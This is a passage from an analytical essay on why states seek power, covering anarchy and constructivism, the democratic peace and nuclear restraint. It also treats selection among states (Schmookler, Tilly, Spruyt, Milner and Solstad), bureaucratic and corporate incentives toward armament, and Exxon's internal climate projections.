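Wendt, who holds that states really do have beliefs and interests, extended this idea in his 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. He argued that states learn from experience whether to treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends, so anarchy doesn't always lead them to behave in the same way. What they learn determines how they respond to each other's weapons. He later remarked that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

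The history of Britain and the United States is good evidence for his view. In 1930 American officials approved War Plan Red, a contingency plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Nobody seriously makes such plans for Britain today, even though there is still no authority above the two countries and Britain now has nuclear weapons that could kill millions of Americans.

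Realists have two replies. Dale Copeland, in an essay on Wendt, argued that states have to worry about future intentions as well as present ones, and a long friendship can't settle what a later government will do. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the worry leads states to arm against some states and not others. The second reply is that many of these friendships depend on power. France and Germany became friends after 1945 while American troops were stationed in Europe and the Soviet Union threatened both. This reply explains well how such friendships begin, but it explains less well why France and Germany did not return to military rivalry after the Soviet Union collapsed, although continued American protection may be part of the reason.

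Donnelly (2015), in *The discourse of anarchy in IR*, doubts that anarchy deserves so much attention. He examined 145 books on international relations published between 1895 and 1978 and found that they rarely used anarchy as a central concept. Scholars can overlook something important for a long time, so this doesn't show that anarchy is unimportant. His better argument is that the so-called effects of anarchy are not effects of anarchy alone. Mearsheimer should accept this, since he needs four other assumptions to reach his conclusion.

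In *Correspondence*, Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) make a similar point against a recent article by Mearsheimer. They note that Mearsheimer himself thinks war between today's great powers is unlikely, so it isn't obvious that fear of war dictates what those powers do. He could answer that war is unlikely because great powers arm to prevent it, which is plausible for the United States and China but much less so for the United States and Britain.

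### The democratic peace

Democracies have fought many wars, but established democracies have rarely or never fought each other. Political scientists call this the democratic peace. One common explanation is that voters and parliaments slow the decision to fight and make a government's plans easier for outsiders to see. Another is that democratic leaders expect each other to settle disputes by compromise, as they do at home. Either could make a government confident enough to show restraint.

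Mearsheimer has replied that a democracy can't count on another democracy to remain one. Germany was a democracy in 1932 and a dictatorship a year later. Other realists doubt the pattern itself. Democracies were rare before 1945, so few pairs of them could have fought, and afterwards most were on the same side against the Soviet Union. Christopher Layne studied crises in which democracies came close to war, such as the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in 1898, and found that the weaker side backed down because it was weaker. In an earlier article, Rosato pointed out that the United States helped overthrow elected governments during the Cold War, including those of Guatemala and Chile.

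These objections weaken the explanations for peace between democracies more than the evidence that it exists. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) found that a hidden cause could explain the pattern away only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. No known rival explanation comes close. Their result concerns only armed conflict, however, so it doesn't rule out covert coups or the pursuit of power by other means. Democracies also keep large forces. In the same correction, Fearon notes a parallel with David Lake's description of democracies as "powerful pacifists", which have strong militaries but little interest in taking territory. If that description is right, democracy affects why a state seeks power more than whether it does.

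### States that did without the bomb

If states wanted as much power as possible, we would expect far more of them to have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Germany, Japan, Sweden and several other countries could have built nuclear weapons decades ago but did not.

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. When President de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993, he attributed it to Soviet expansion in southern Africa, the Cuban troops who had been arriving in Angola since 1975, and South Africa's isolation, which meant that it could not expect help if attacked. The government had planned to keep the bombs secret unless an invasion threatened. It would then reveal them privately to the United States or other Western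 powers, and if those powers still did not step in, it would announce or test a bomb openly.

By the time de Klerk took office in 1989, the threat was fading. In December 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, and South Africa to give up control of Namibia. The Berlin Wall fell two months after he became president. He ordered the weapons dismantled, and in July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all members except those that had nuclear weapons when it was drawn up promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later checked the records and found no sign that anything was missing.

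This sequence fits Waltz's theory well. The South African government built weapons when it felt threatened and alone, stopped at six, and gave them up when the threat receded. The sequence is harder to reconcile with the view that states can never have enough power. South African leaders couldn't know who would threaten them in twenty years, and keeping the six finished bombs would have guarded against that uncertainty with little further effort.

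Fear may not be the whole explanation, though. De Klerk was also negotiating an end to white minority rule, and many observers suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to the African National Congress. The Cuban withdrawal and the negotiations came so close together that we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. But the African National Congress has led every government since 1994 and has not rebuilt the weapons, which suggests that a state without serious external enemies can do without them. South Africa did keep a means of rebuilding them, because it kept the enriched uranium, some of which it later used to make medical isotopes.

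Realists can reply that Mearsheimer's theory is about great powers, which South Africa never was. They can also point out that Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear weapons, and that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. These are good replies, but each adds a condition to the theory. States do without the bomb when they have a protector, when a stronger state can punish them for building it, or when nobody threatens them much. Threats also don't always produce a quick response. India tested a nuclear device ten years after China's first test, but assembled weapons only in the late 1980s, when Pakistan was acquiring its own.

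Ukraine inherited a large number of Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep them to deter Russia, and he thought it unlikely that Ukraine would hand them to the state it feared most. Ukraine gave them up in return for written assurances about its territory, and the last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer's prediction was wrong, but the Russian attacks made his advice look better. It isn't clear that the weapons would have protected Ukraine, which never had the codes to launch the missiles, but other governments can still conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous.

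### When insecurity produces a drive for power

The evidence fits the claim that insecurity leads states to seek more power under certain conditions better than the claim that states maximise power. Insecurity has this effect when a rival could do a state grave harm, when attack looks easy or the rival could build up faster than the state could respond, when the state can't check what the rival is doing, and when no ally will reliably protect it. Where most of these conditions are missing, states often stop building up power early, and sometimes they reverse the build-up.

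China shows that this can also be true of a great power. It tested its first bomb in 1964 and for decades kept only a few hundred warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands. Chinese leaders seem to have thought that being able to retaliate was enough. Since about 2020 China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, to around 600 warheads by early 2025. Some analysts think it is doing so because it fears that better American missiles and missile defences could stop it from retaliating. If they are right, China still wants only to be able to retaliate, but thinks it now needs more warheads to do so. If China keeps building long after it could retaliate against any attack, Mearsheimer will have the better explanation.

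Mearsheimer's own recent statements can be read in the weaker way. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, reviews 226 years of great-power rivalry. A summary of the article by India's World, under the same title, quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". States can compete for security while wanting only enough of it. He also treats Russia's present alignment with China as an anomaly, because he thinks Russia and the United States have strong reasons to join against China, the stronger rising power.

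The conditional claim gives weaker support than offensive realism to the premise that states tend towards more power. It is still worrying, because its conditions are most likely to hold between the strongest states, which have the most dangerous weapons and no higher power to protect them. However, fear does not easily explain everything those states have built. The Soviet Union and the United States could each have destroyed the other after absorbing an attack long before their arsenals peaked, and both kept adding warheads.

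## How competition spreads kinds of state that nobody chose

Selection for power is the spread of practices that help societies win contests. If it is strong enough, states will gradually become more powerful even under leaders who are neither frightened nor ambitious.

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) took this idea from Darwin, whose theory needs only a variety of forms and a steady process that selects among them. Schmookler doubted what he took to be the common view, that people do the selecting in human history by trying out ways of farming, governing or travelling and keeping the ones that serve them best. He thought ten thousand years of such choices should have left people better off than the record shows they were for most of that time.

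### One aggressive tribe

Schmookler imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all choose it. Then one tribe sets out to conquer the others. It kills the people of the first tribe it attacks and takes their land. It defeats a second tribe and makes its people live and work under the conqueror's rules. A third flees to poorer country, and the aggressor takes the land it left. A fourth fights. To hold out against an enemy with better weapons or organisation, it has to acquire something similar, so it keeps its independence by becoming more like the aggressor.

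In all four cases, the aggressor's way of life spreads. In Schmookler's words, "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". One aggressive tribe is enough to cause this spread, and the others cannot prevent it by being peaceful.

Each outcome has happened many times. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where the Moriori had kept a law against killing for centuries. The Moriori met in council and decided to keep it, and the invaders killed or enslaved them. Rome turned Gaul into a group of Latin-speaking provinces. The anthropologist James Scott argued that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the taxes and conscription of the valley kingdoms. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the Japanese abolished their feudal domains and introduced conscription within about twenty years.

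The parable rests on three assumptions, one of which is that nobody can escape contact for long. The third tribe can get away only if there is empty land that nobody else wants. The sea gave Japan similar isolation for two centuries, and its rulers felt little need to improve their guns, but steamships ended that isolation.

Schmookler also assumes that no authority can punish the aggressor. If one could, the peaceful tribes could stay as they were. He also leaves out the possibility that the neighbours might band together before they fall one by one. Waltz expected states to do this against any state that grew too strong. An alliance still needs enough power to win, but its members can pool their strength, so each has less need to copy the aggressor.

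Finally, the aggressor's advantage must come from something others can adopt, such as military drill or a tax office. If it comes from a gifted general, his conquests may collapse when he dies and leave no new way of life behind.

Schmookler saw limits to what selection explains. He wrote that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them, and that single events may depend on luck or one leader's wisdom. He called selection "simply indifferent" to people's welfare, so it does not always favor what hurts them. A society needs some order and enough food to be strong, and its people benefit from both. But he feared that they benefit only as a well-fed dairy cow does, until she is worth more as meat.

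Schmookler's picture of the time before civilisation is less convincing. He describes hunting bands as largely free of coercion and contained by natural limits, so that the struggle for power begins only when societies become able to grow without end. Archaeologists have since found many signs of deadly fighting between groups that had no states or cities. If they are right, the struggle is older than Schmookler thought and the world before civilisation was less peaceful, though the reasoning of his parable does not depend on this.

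### How fast a practice spreads

*Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms* (Cofnas, 2018) explains that scholars who model cultural change can predict how a practice will spread if they know how common it is and how large an advantage it gives. A simple version of the calculation shows how strong selection has to be.

Suppose that 10 per cent of societies have a practice, such as a standing army, and that in each generation these societies leave 5 per cent more successors than the others do. For every nine societies without the practice there is one with it, so the ratio of those with it to those without it starts at 1/9. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 1.05. When 90 per cent of societies have the practice, the ratio will be 9, which is 81 times as large. Since 1.05 multiplied by itself 90 times is about 81, this takes about 90 generations. The same calculation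 for other advantages gives these results:

| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from 10% to 90% | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 442 | About 11,000 |
| 5% | 90 | About 2,250 |
| 20% | 24 | About 600 |
| 50% | 11 | About 270 |

Competition between states spreads practices that give an advantage, whether or not they improve people's lives. A practice that made everyone miserable would spread as fast as one that made everyone happy if both gave the same advantage. Misery affects the spread only if it reduces that advantage, as it may when unhappy people flee, revolt or work badly.

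The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays the same for 90 generations, but new technology usually changes it sooner. Suppose societies organised around cavalry have the 5 per cent advantage for 20 generations, and then a new weapon gives it to societies organised around infantry for the next 20. The cavalry societies rise from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent and then fall back to 10. If the advantage keeps alternating like this, neither kind takes over. This illustrates Assadi's observation that competition has little time to eliminate unsuitable practices when technology changes fast.

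But a state that can raise money quickly, train officers and try out foreign inventions will do well whether cavalry or infantry is stronger. So rapid change may preserve a variety of weapons and customs while spreading the ability to tax, borrow and adapt.

Cofnas discusses a different objection to such models, which William Durham raised in 1991 and Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin raised again in 2005. A ruler can impose a practice on a whole population by decree, so its spread may depend on the force behind it rather than on people's willingness to copy it. This objection barely weakens the parable, in which the second tribe adopts the aggressor's ways under that kind of force. But it means that useless practices can spread along with useful ones. Latin spread with the Roman legions, although it probably gave them no more military advantage than Gaulish would have. That many states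 share a practice is therefore weak evidence that it makes them powerful.

Cofnas also argues that early human bands escaped blind selection in one respect. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he says that majority coalitions controlled these bands and deliberately shaped their moral rules for the common good. Members could gather and outvote or expel a bully, but states have had much more trouble doing the same to a powerful state.

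### War and the states of Europe

European history is the usual test case. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he attributed this decline mainly to war. Armies grew larger and more expensive, so rulers needed more men and money. To get them, rulers had to count people, assess property, put down local lords and bargain with the wealthy. The offices that did this work remained after each war ended. Rulers tended to lose territory to rivals who did this work better.

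Tilly thought nobody had designed the result. Kings wanted to win the next war, and tax departments, courts and central administrations were largely by-products of their efforts. Russia's rulers relied on coercion because they had few rich cities to tax, while Venice and the Dutch Republic could hire soldiers and ships with merchants' money. England and France combined the two methods, and in the long run the others had to move towards that combination or fall behind.

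Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, accepts that war made governments bigger, but asks why the winner was the territorial state, in which one authority rules everyone inside fixed borders. Its two promising rivals in the fourteenth century were the city-states of northern Italy, such as Venice and Florence, and the leagues of towns in Germany. The greatest of these leagues was the Hansa, whose 160 to 200 towns dominated northern commerce.

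These rivals could plausibly have won a military contest. In the middle of the fifteenth century the revenue of Venice and its mainland was 60 per cent higher than that of France. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army numbered about 14,000 a century and a half later. The Hansa fought several kingdoms, and no particular defeat caused its decline. Population size does not explain the outcome well either, since the Dutch Republic became a leading power with about as many people as Venice.

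Spruyt starts with trade. A merchant in medieval France might have to deal with coins from 300 mints, and with different weights, measures and laws in every district. French kings cut the number of mints to about 30 by the early fourteenth century. They did it for their own benefit, because richer towns paid more tax. The Hansa never managed anything similar, because its towns distrusted one another and some made money by manipulating their own measures. Venice ruled its mainland towns almost as colonies and kept some of their industries from competing with its own.

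The Hansa also had trouble keeping its promises to outsiders. In 1437 its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the league insisted that they should still enjoy the concessions England had made. When English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns so that they could tell which ships had trading privileges, the league refused. A king, by contrast, could say who his subjects were and commit them to an agreement.

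Kings therefore preferred to deal with other rulers of the same kind. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hansa, but they let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as independent cities. Each city was much weaker than the league had been at its height, but each fitted a system of separate territories, and all three survived for many more generations. Meanwhile, German princes copied the administration of territorial states, and towns left the league to put themselves under a prince or to act on their own.

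This account explains the survival of tiny states better than Tilly's does. It is weaker on the Italian city-states, which declined even though other rulers recognised them, until Napoleon put an end to them. Recognition may have been necessary for survival, but it was not sufficient. War also matters in Spruyt's account, since he thinks that unified states with integrated economies won more wars.

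He changes the part that people's choices play in the story. A town that left the Hansa for a prince's protection was making a choice, quite possibly a good one. Merchants had asked for common weights and reliable courts. Schmookler's four outcomes make it hard to see that many people got something they wanted along the way, even though no town chose a Europe made up entirely of territorial states.

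### Railways, telephones and tractors

Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad used a much larger body of evidence to test the effect of competition. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), they ask why many countries adopted many technologies quickly and at the same time in some periods.

Most countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad. It usually threatens somebody's business, land or job, and those people lobby the government to block it. In Milner and Solstad's model, the government weighs this lobbying against the support of consumers who want the technology and the risk of being too weak if another state challenges it. A state backs down when its opponent is much stronger, so only states of similar strength press a dispute to the end.

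The danger therefore depends on how evenly the world's power is spread. Suppose a state of middling strength will stand up to any rival within 10 points of its own strength. If its possible rivals range evenly from 40 points weaker to 40 points stronger, a quarter of them are that close. If the range shrinks to 20 points either way, half of them are. When power is spread more evenly, states contest more disputes, and governments have more reason to overrule the lobbies.

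Milner and Solstad used records of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and farm tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the yearly growth in each technology's use per person until it became outdated. They measured how concentrated power was among states with a standard index built from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index would be 0 if all states had equal shares and 1 if a single state had everything.

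A typical fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, goes with a rise in the annual growth of technology use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. At the faster rate, use doubles about four years sooner. The estimated effect is larger than that of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country is. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which help little against a foreign threat, the effect grew by about 20 per cent, as we would expect if security is part of the reason.

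The main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, but it is less precise than it looks, because concentration has the same value for every country in a given year. That leaves fewer than 200 separate measurements of it. Milner and Solstad therefore also run a test that averages all countries and technologies into one figure per year. In that test, concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation. The estimated effect falls by about a third when they allow for the spread of democracy.

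They also looked at which came first, and found that past changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration. They acknowledge that this does not prove causation. One problem is that the index includes a country's steel and energy figures, which partly reflect the technology it already uses, although the results held when they dropped those figures. A harder problem is that there is only one world to observe, with a few large swings in concentration over two centuries in which much else changed.

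Their case study of Sweden makes the statistics easier to believe. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Landowners feared what industry would do to their political position, and some opponents said railways would spread cholera. Sweden stayed out of the Crimean War, which broke out in October 1853, but parliament soon decided on large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw their financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Their military uses had been known for years, so new information does not explain the change. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building them.

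Sweden is an example of imitation, the fourth outcome in the parable. Its parliament backed railways out of fear of war. Sweden also shows that imitation can benefit people, since the railways cut freight rates by more than half and most people gained from them.

### How long states last

If competition also eliminates states, we might expect to see traces of this in how long states last. Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset, which he describes in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Hobson (2024), gives rough dates for the formation and end of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties around 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp considers Weber's definition of the state outdated. He counts as a state any set of central institutions that extracts resources by coercion from the people of a bounded territory and imposes rules on them.

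Kemp reports that Samuel Arbesman's study of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. A later study of hundreds of premodern states, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues, found that the risk of ending rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. If some states were permanently better at competing than others, the risk should instead fall with age, because the weak ones would tend to die young and most of those that reached 200 would be strong.

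Neither study suggests that competition selects for states that last. This could be because rivals keep improving, so a state that was well organised for its time gradually loses its lead. Or states may decay from within, through corruption or quarrels over succession, whatever their neighbours do. The dates alone can't be used to separate these explanations, because an end in the dataset may be a conquest, a coup, a change of dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire. Kemp calls the dataset provisional and hopes to add the causes. It also leaves out city-states, so it can't be used to test Spruyt's argument.

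### Where choice remains

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) offers a way to reconcile competitive pressure with choice. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and societies must adjust to it. Many historians and sociologists reject this view because, when they study a particular machine closely, they find people making choices about it at every stage. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right because they look at different scales.

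In one workshop, or over a few years, people can often choose a design for reasons unrelated to power. But over many societies and several generations, choices that leave a society poorer or weaker in war become harder to keep up, because rivals may defeat it, outsell it or frighten it into changing course. Dafoe called this military-economic adaptationism, the view that competition narrows the large-scale outcomes but leaves the details open.

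Railways are a good example. The Swedish parliament could refuse them for a quarter of a century. Countries chose different track widths, and some left construction to private companies while others had the state build the lines. But by 1900 every European great power had a large network.

The theory is hard to test unless we say in advance which features of states competition should determine. Otherwise we can call every similarity between states a result of competition and every difference a local detail. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, large armies, advanced industry and big research budgets, as Dafoe's argument would lead us to expect. But the United States holds competitive elections and China is a one-party state, and decades of rivalry have not removed that difference. It may matter more to the people who live there than most of what the two countries have in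 common.

### What conquest no longer does

Schmookler's first two outcomes have become rare. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that about a third of the states she counted since 1816 had ceased to exist by 2000, most of them through violence. Hardly any of the violent deaths came after 1945. Among the exceptions, North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, though an American-led coalition restored it seven months later. Fazal attributes much of the decline in violent deaths to a norm against conquest, which the United States did a lot to promote.

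Selection by elimination is very slow under these conditions. Suppose 20 of 200 states have some useful practice, and every 25 years a state without it is conquered and replaced by one that has it. The practice would still take 160 conquests, or 4,000 years, to reach 90 per cent of states. So if competition still spreads ways of organising a state, it must do so mostly by getting existing states to change.

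Competition can spread a kind of state even when no country is annexed. Fazal argues that powerful states which might once have annexed a country now tend to replace its government. Economic failure can also lead countries to abandon a system. Most of the Soviet Union's successor states gave up central planning after it broke up in 1991, though it had not been conquered. The norm against conquest may also not last. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to subdue a whole country, and if such attempts begin to succeed, conquest could again become an important influence on which kinds of state survive.

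Many weak states survive without changing much. Somalia had no effective central government for about two decades after 1991, yet no stronger neighbour absorbed it, contrary to what Schmookler's parable implies. Ethiopia sent in its army in 2006 but withdrew a little over two years later, and Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations throughout. Spruyt's point about recognition helps explain this. Other governments now protect almost any state with recognised borders, however little power it has, just as the princes at Westphalia accepted Lübeck.

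Much of the copying between states may have little to do with power. The political scientist Martha Finnemore found that many governments set up science ministries after the United Nations agency UNESCO began recommending them, even in countries with very few scientists. Spruyt also acknowledges that rulers imitate successful states partly to gain legitimacy. The two motives can be hard to separate, even in one ruler. Peter the Great of Russia built a navy on Western models, and he also taxed beards because he wanted his subjects to look like Western Europeans.

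If states copy each other for the sake of power, they should do so more when threats increase. Milner and Solstad found that countries responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption of a technology when world power was less concentrated, which we would not expect if countries were only following fashion. But the 20 technologies in the study are physical things such as trucks and power stations, and the result may not hold for ministries, constitutions or school systems.

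So selection partly supports the premise that states tend towards more power. It explains why every great power today has modern industry and an effective tax system, but not why a particular government adds a particular weapon. Selection was probably harsher before 1945 than it has been since.

Schmookler's argument depends heavily on his assumption that nobody can punish an aggressor, as Costa Rica shows. It abolished its army in December 1948, and within days armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua. The Organization of American States, a regional body to which both countries belonged, intervened and the invasion collapsed. The organisation intervened again after a second invasion in 1955, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Costa Rica, which still has no army, chose peace next to a hostile neighbour and kept its territory because stronger states were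 willing to enforce a rule on its behalf. The United States could not have counted on other states to protect it in the same way.

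## Rulers, officials and companies that gain from growth and control

By the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, more than it needed to retaliate, partly because of domestic politics. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam recounts that White House advisers thought 450 Minuteman missiles would do as much as the 950 that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was requesting. When President Kennedy asked about this, McNamara agreed with the advisers but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

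By McNamara's account, fear of the Soviet Union did not require the other 500 missiles. But they gave Air Force officers commands, manufacturers contracts and congressional districts jobs, while everyone bore the risk of nuclear war. If many decisions are like this one, states build up power largely because particular people benefit from it, and those people would press for more even if the country were safe.

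### Kemp's few culprits

In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp (2025) applies this idea to all of recorded history. He describes history as a struggle to control decisions, resources that other people need, violence and information. He calls a society a Goliath if it consists of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. A Goliath may centre on a state, but it also includes the hierarchies of master over slave and rich over poor. On this view, saying that states compete for power is a little misleading, because the people at the top of them do much of the competing.

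Kemp made the modern version of the argument in a BBC article about "agents of doom". According to a summary by CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk, he argues that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". Penguin, the publisher of his book, names the fossil fuel industry, big technology companies and military-industrial complexes in its summary.

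The argument is that only a few organisations have the resources to cause global damage. An individual cannot build a hydrogen bomb, and one household's heating makes no measurable difference to the climate. The leaders of these organisations collect the profits or promotions while the public shares the damage, and secrecy keeps the public from finding out in time to object. The claim that only a few organisations can cause such damage is very strong for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for climate change, where the damage comes from billions of small purchases, and it could become weaker for engineered diseases if the equipment gets cheap.

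Kemp thinks most past states preyed on their subjects, and he gives Somalia under the dictator Siad Barre as a recent example. He reports that a decade after Barre's government fell in 1991, maternal mortality had dropped by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Most indicators had improved even relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of the state's collapse, because Somalia was already in civil war during Barre's last years, and comparing two dates leaves out the famine of 1992. But it does suggest that Barre's rule had done most Somalis little good.

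Kemp traces competition among companies and countries to human psychology, rather than blaming everything on a handful of bad people. He warns that we are doomed in the long term unless we deal with whatever drives arms races. If many people want status and control, removing those now in power will mostly let others like them take over.

### An agency that wants a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen, who had worked at the Pentagon, showed how officials could make a government grow without bad intentions. He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, rank and influence tend to come with it.

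Suppose a legislature values Q squadrons of missiles at 10Q − Q², and each squadron costs 6.

| Squadrons | Value to the legislature | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The first squadron adds 9 to the value and the second adds 7, so each is worth its cost of 6. The third adds only 5, so the efficient number is two. But Niskanen assumed that only the agency knows the costs, and that it can make the legislature a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agency offers four squadrons for 24. The legislature does no worse by accepting than by having no missiles, so it accepts, and the agency gets twice the efficient output. The agency can't go up to five, because they would cost 30 and the legislature would pay only 25.

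A small change in what officials are assumed to want gives a very different result. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger suggested in 1974 that officials prefer money left over after the work is done, which they can spend on staff, travel or favourite projects. An agency with this preference would offer two squadrons for 16 and keep 4. Taxpayers would still overpay, but the country would have the right number of missiles. Niskanen later accepted that spare money better describes what officials want. His original model is therefore a weak basis for claiming that officials make states too powerful, although it may still explain why states are expensive.

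Later evidence is also mixed on whether officials gain when their agencies grow. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that the growth of an American federal agency had at most a small effect on its employees' salaries. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office near the minister to a large department full of routine work. Budgets also shrink, as when American military spending fell from about 9 per cent of national income in 1968 to about 3 per cent in 2000.

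The usual objection to Niskanen is that legislatures monitor agencies. A legislature that discovers the true cost can order two squadrons for 12. It can hire auditors, ask a rival agency for a quote, or wait for complaints from people the agency has harmed. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found in 1983 that the Federal Trade Commission, which many people thought was out of control, had followed changes in the views of the congressional committees that oversaw it.

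Monitoring works less well for weapons because of secrecy. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about some enormous plants the army was building. Secretary Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plants belonged to the atomic bomb project, which cost about two billion dollars and which almost nobody in Congress knew about.

A legislature may also want more weapons than the public does. Suppose members of the committee in charge have missile factories in their districts, so the committee values Q squadrons at 14Q − Q². The fourth squadron then adds 7 and the fifth adds 5, so the committee will order four even if it knows every cost and the agency asks for nothing. This is closer than Niskanen's model to the problem McNamara faced, because members of Congress wanted more missiles than he did.

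### Arms makers and the Pentagon

President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the influence of the "military-industrial complex." Arms makers can gain this influence by spreading their work over many districts, donating to campaigns, and hiring officials who used to buy from them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that in 2019 fourteen large contractors employed more than 1,700 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials in the Defense Department. Officials who hope for a job at a contractor have a reason not to annoy it, though the hiring doesn't prove that any decision was corrupt, since former officials also know a lot about weapons.

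In 2012 the US Army wanted to save money by pausing upgrades to its Abrams tanks for several years. Congress paid for the upgrades anyway, with strong support from members from Ohio, where the tank plant is. But contractors don't always keep their programs. In 2009 the government ended production of the F-22 fighter at 187 aircraft, although its makers had suppliers in more than forty states.

The government sometimes seeks out the companies. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, the Obama administration tried to attract technology entrepreneurs to defence work, without much success. The main exception was the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who joined the Pentagon's Defence Innovation Board. The essay concludes that the Pentagon seemed to be trying to win over a reluctant Silicon Valley. If so, the companies have not simply talked the state into buying from them.

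### Why companies can profit from danger

An external cost is harm that a transaction does to people who have no part in it. A power station that burns coal, for example, earns money from its customers and damages the climate for everyone else. Limited liability makes the problem worse when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose a project has a 99 per cent chance of earning $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. On average the project leaves the world about $40 billion worse off. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so on average they gain almost $9 billion.

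States sometimes limit companies' liability for the harm they cause. In 1957 the United States capped what nuclear plant operators would have to pay after an accident, because companies were unwilling to build the plants otherwise.

The owners face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but they have a far larger share of the gain. A founder who expects to make billions from a project may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, while a farmer in Bangladesh who expects nothing from it would refuse.

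A legislature could forbid such projects or tax the harm, but the people who gain are usually better organised than the people who lose. Suppose a rule would save ten million people $10 each and cost three companies $20 million each. The rule is worth having because the public would gain $100 million and the companies would lose $60 million. Yet each company would spend a few million dollars to stop it, while few citizens would spend an evening campaigning for it to save $10. The citizens face a collective action problem, which the companies largely avoid because there are only three of them.

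Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the best-known account, published in 1971, George Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But capture can end. Although the big airlines fought to keep the board, Congress removed most of its powers in 1978, and it closed a few years later.

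In a 2019 study, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying by companies lowered the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. The bill, which would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. If their estimate is right, lobbying significantly reduced the bill's chances, but the bill might well have failed without it.

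### What Exxon knew

The oil company Exxon's knowledge of its own external costs is better documented than any other company's. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with what happened to the climate. It reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by Exxon's and later ExxonMobil's scientists. Twelve of these documents, dated 1977 to 2003, projected future temperatures. They contained 16 projections, most of them from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.

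Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 per cent, were consistent with the temperatures that followed. Counting each graph or table only once makes it ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. On average the scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

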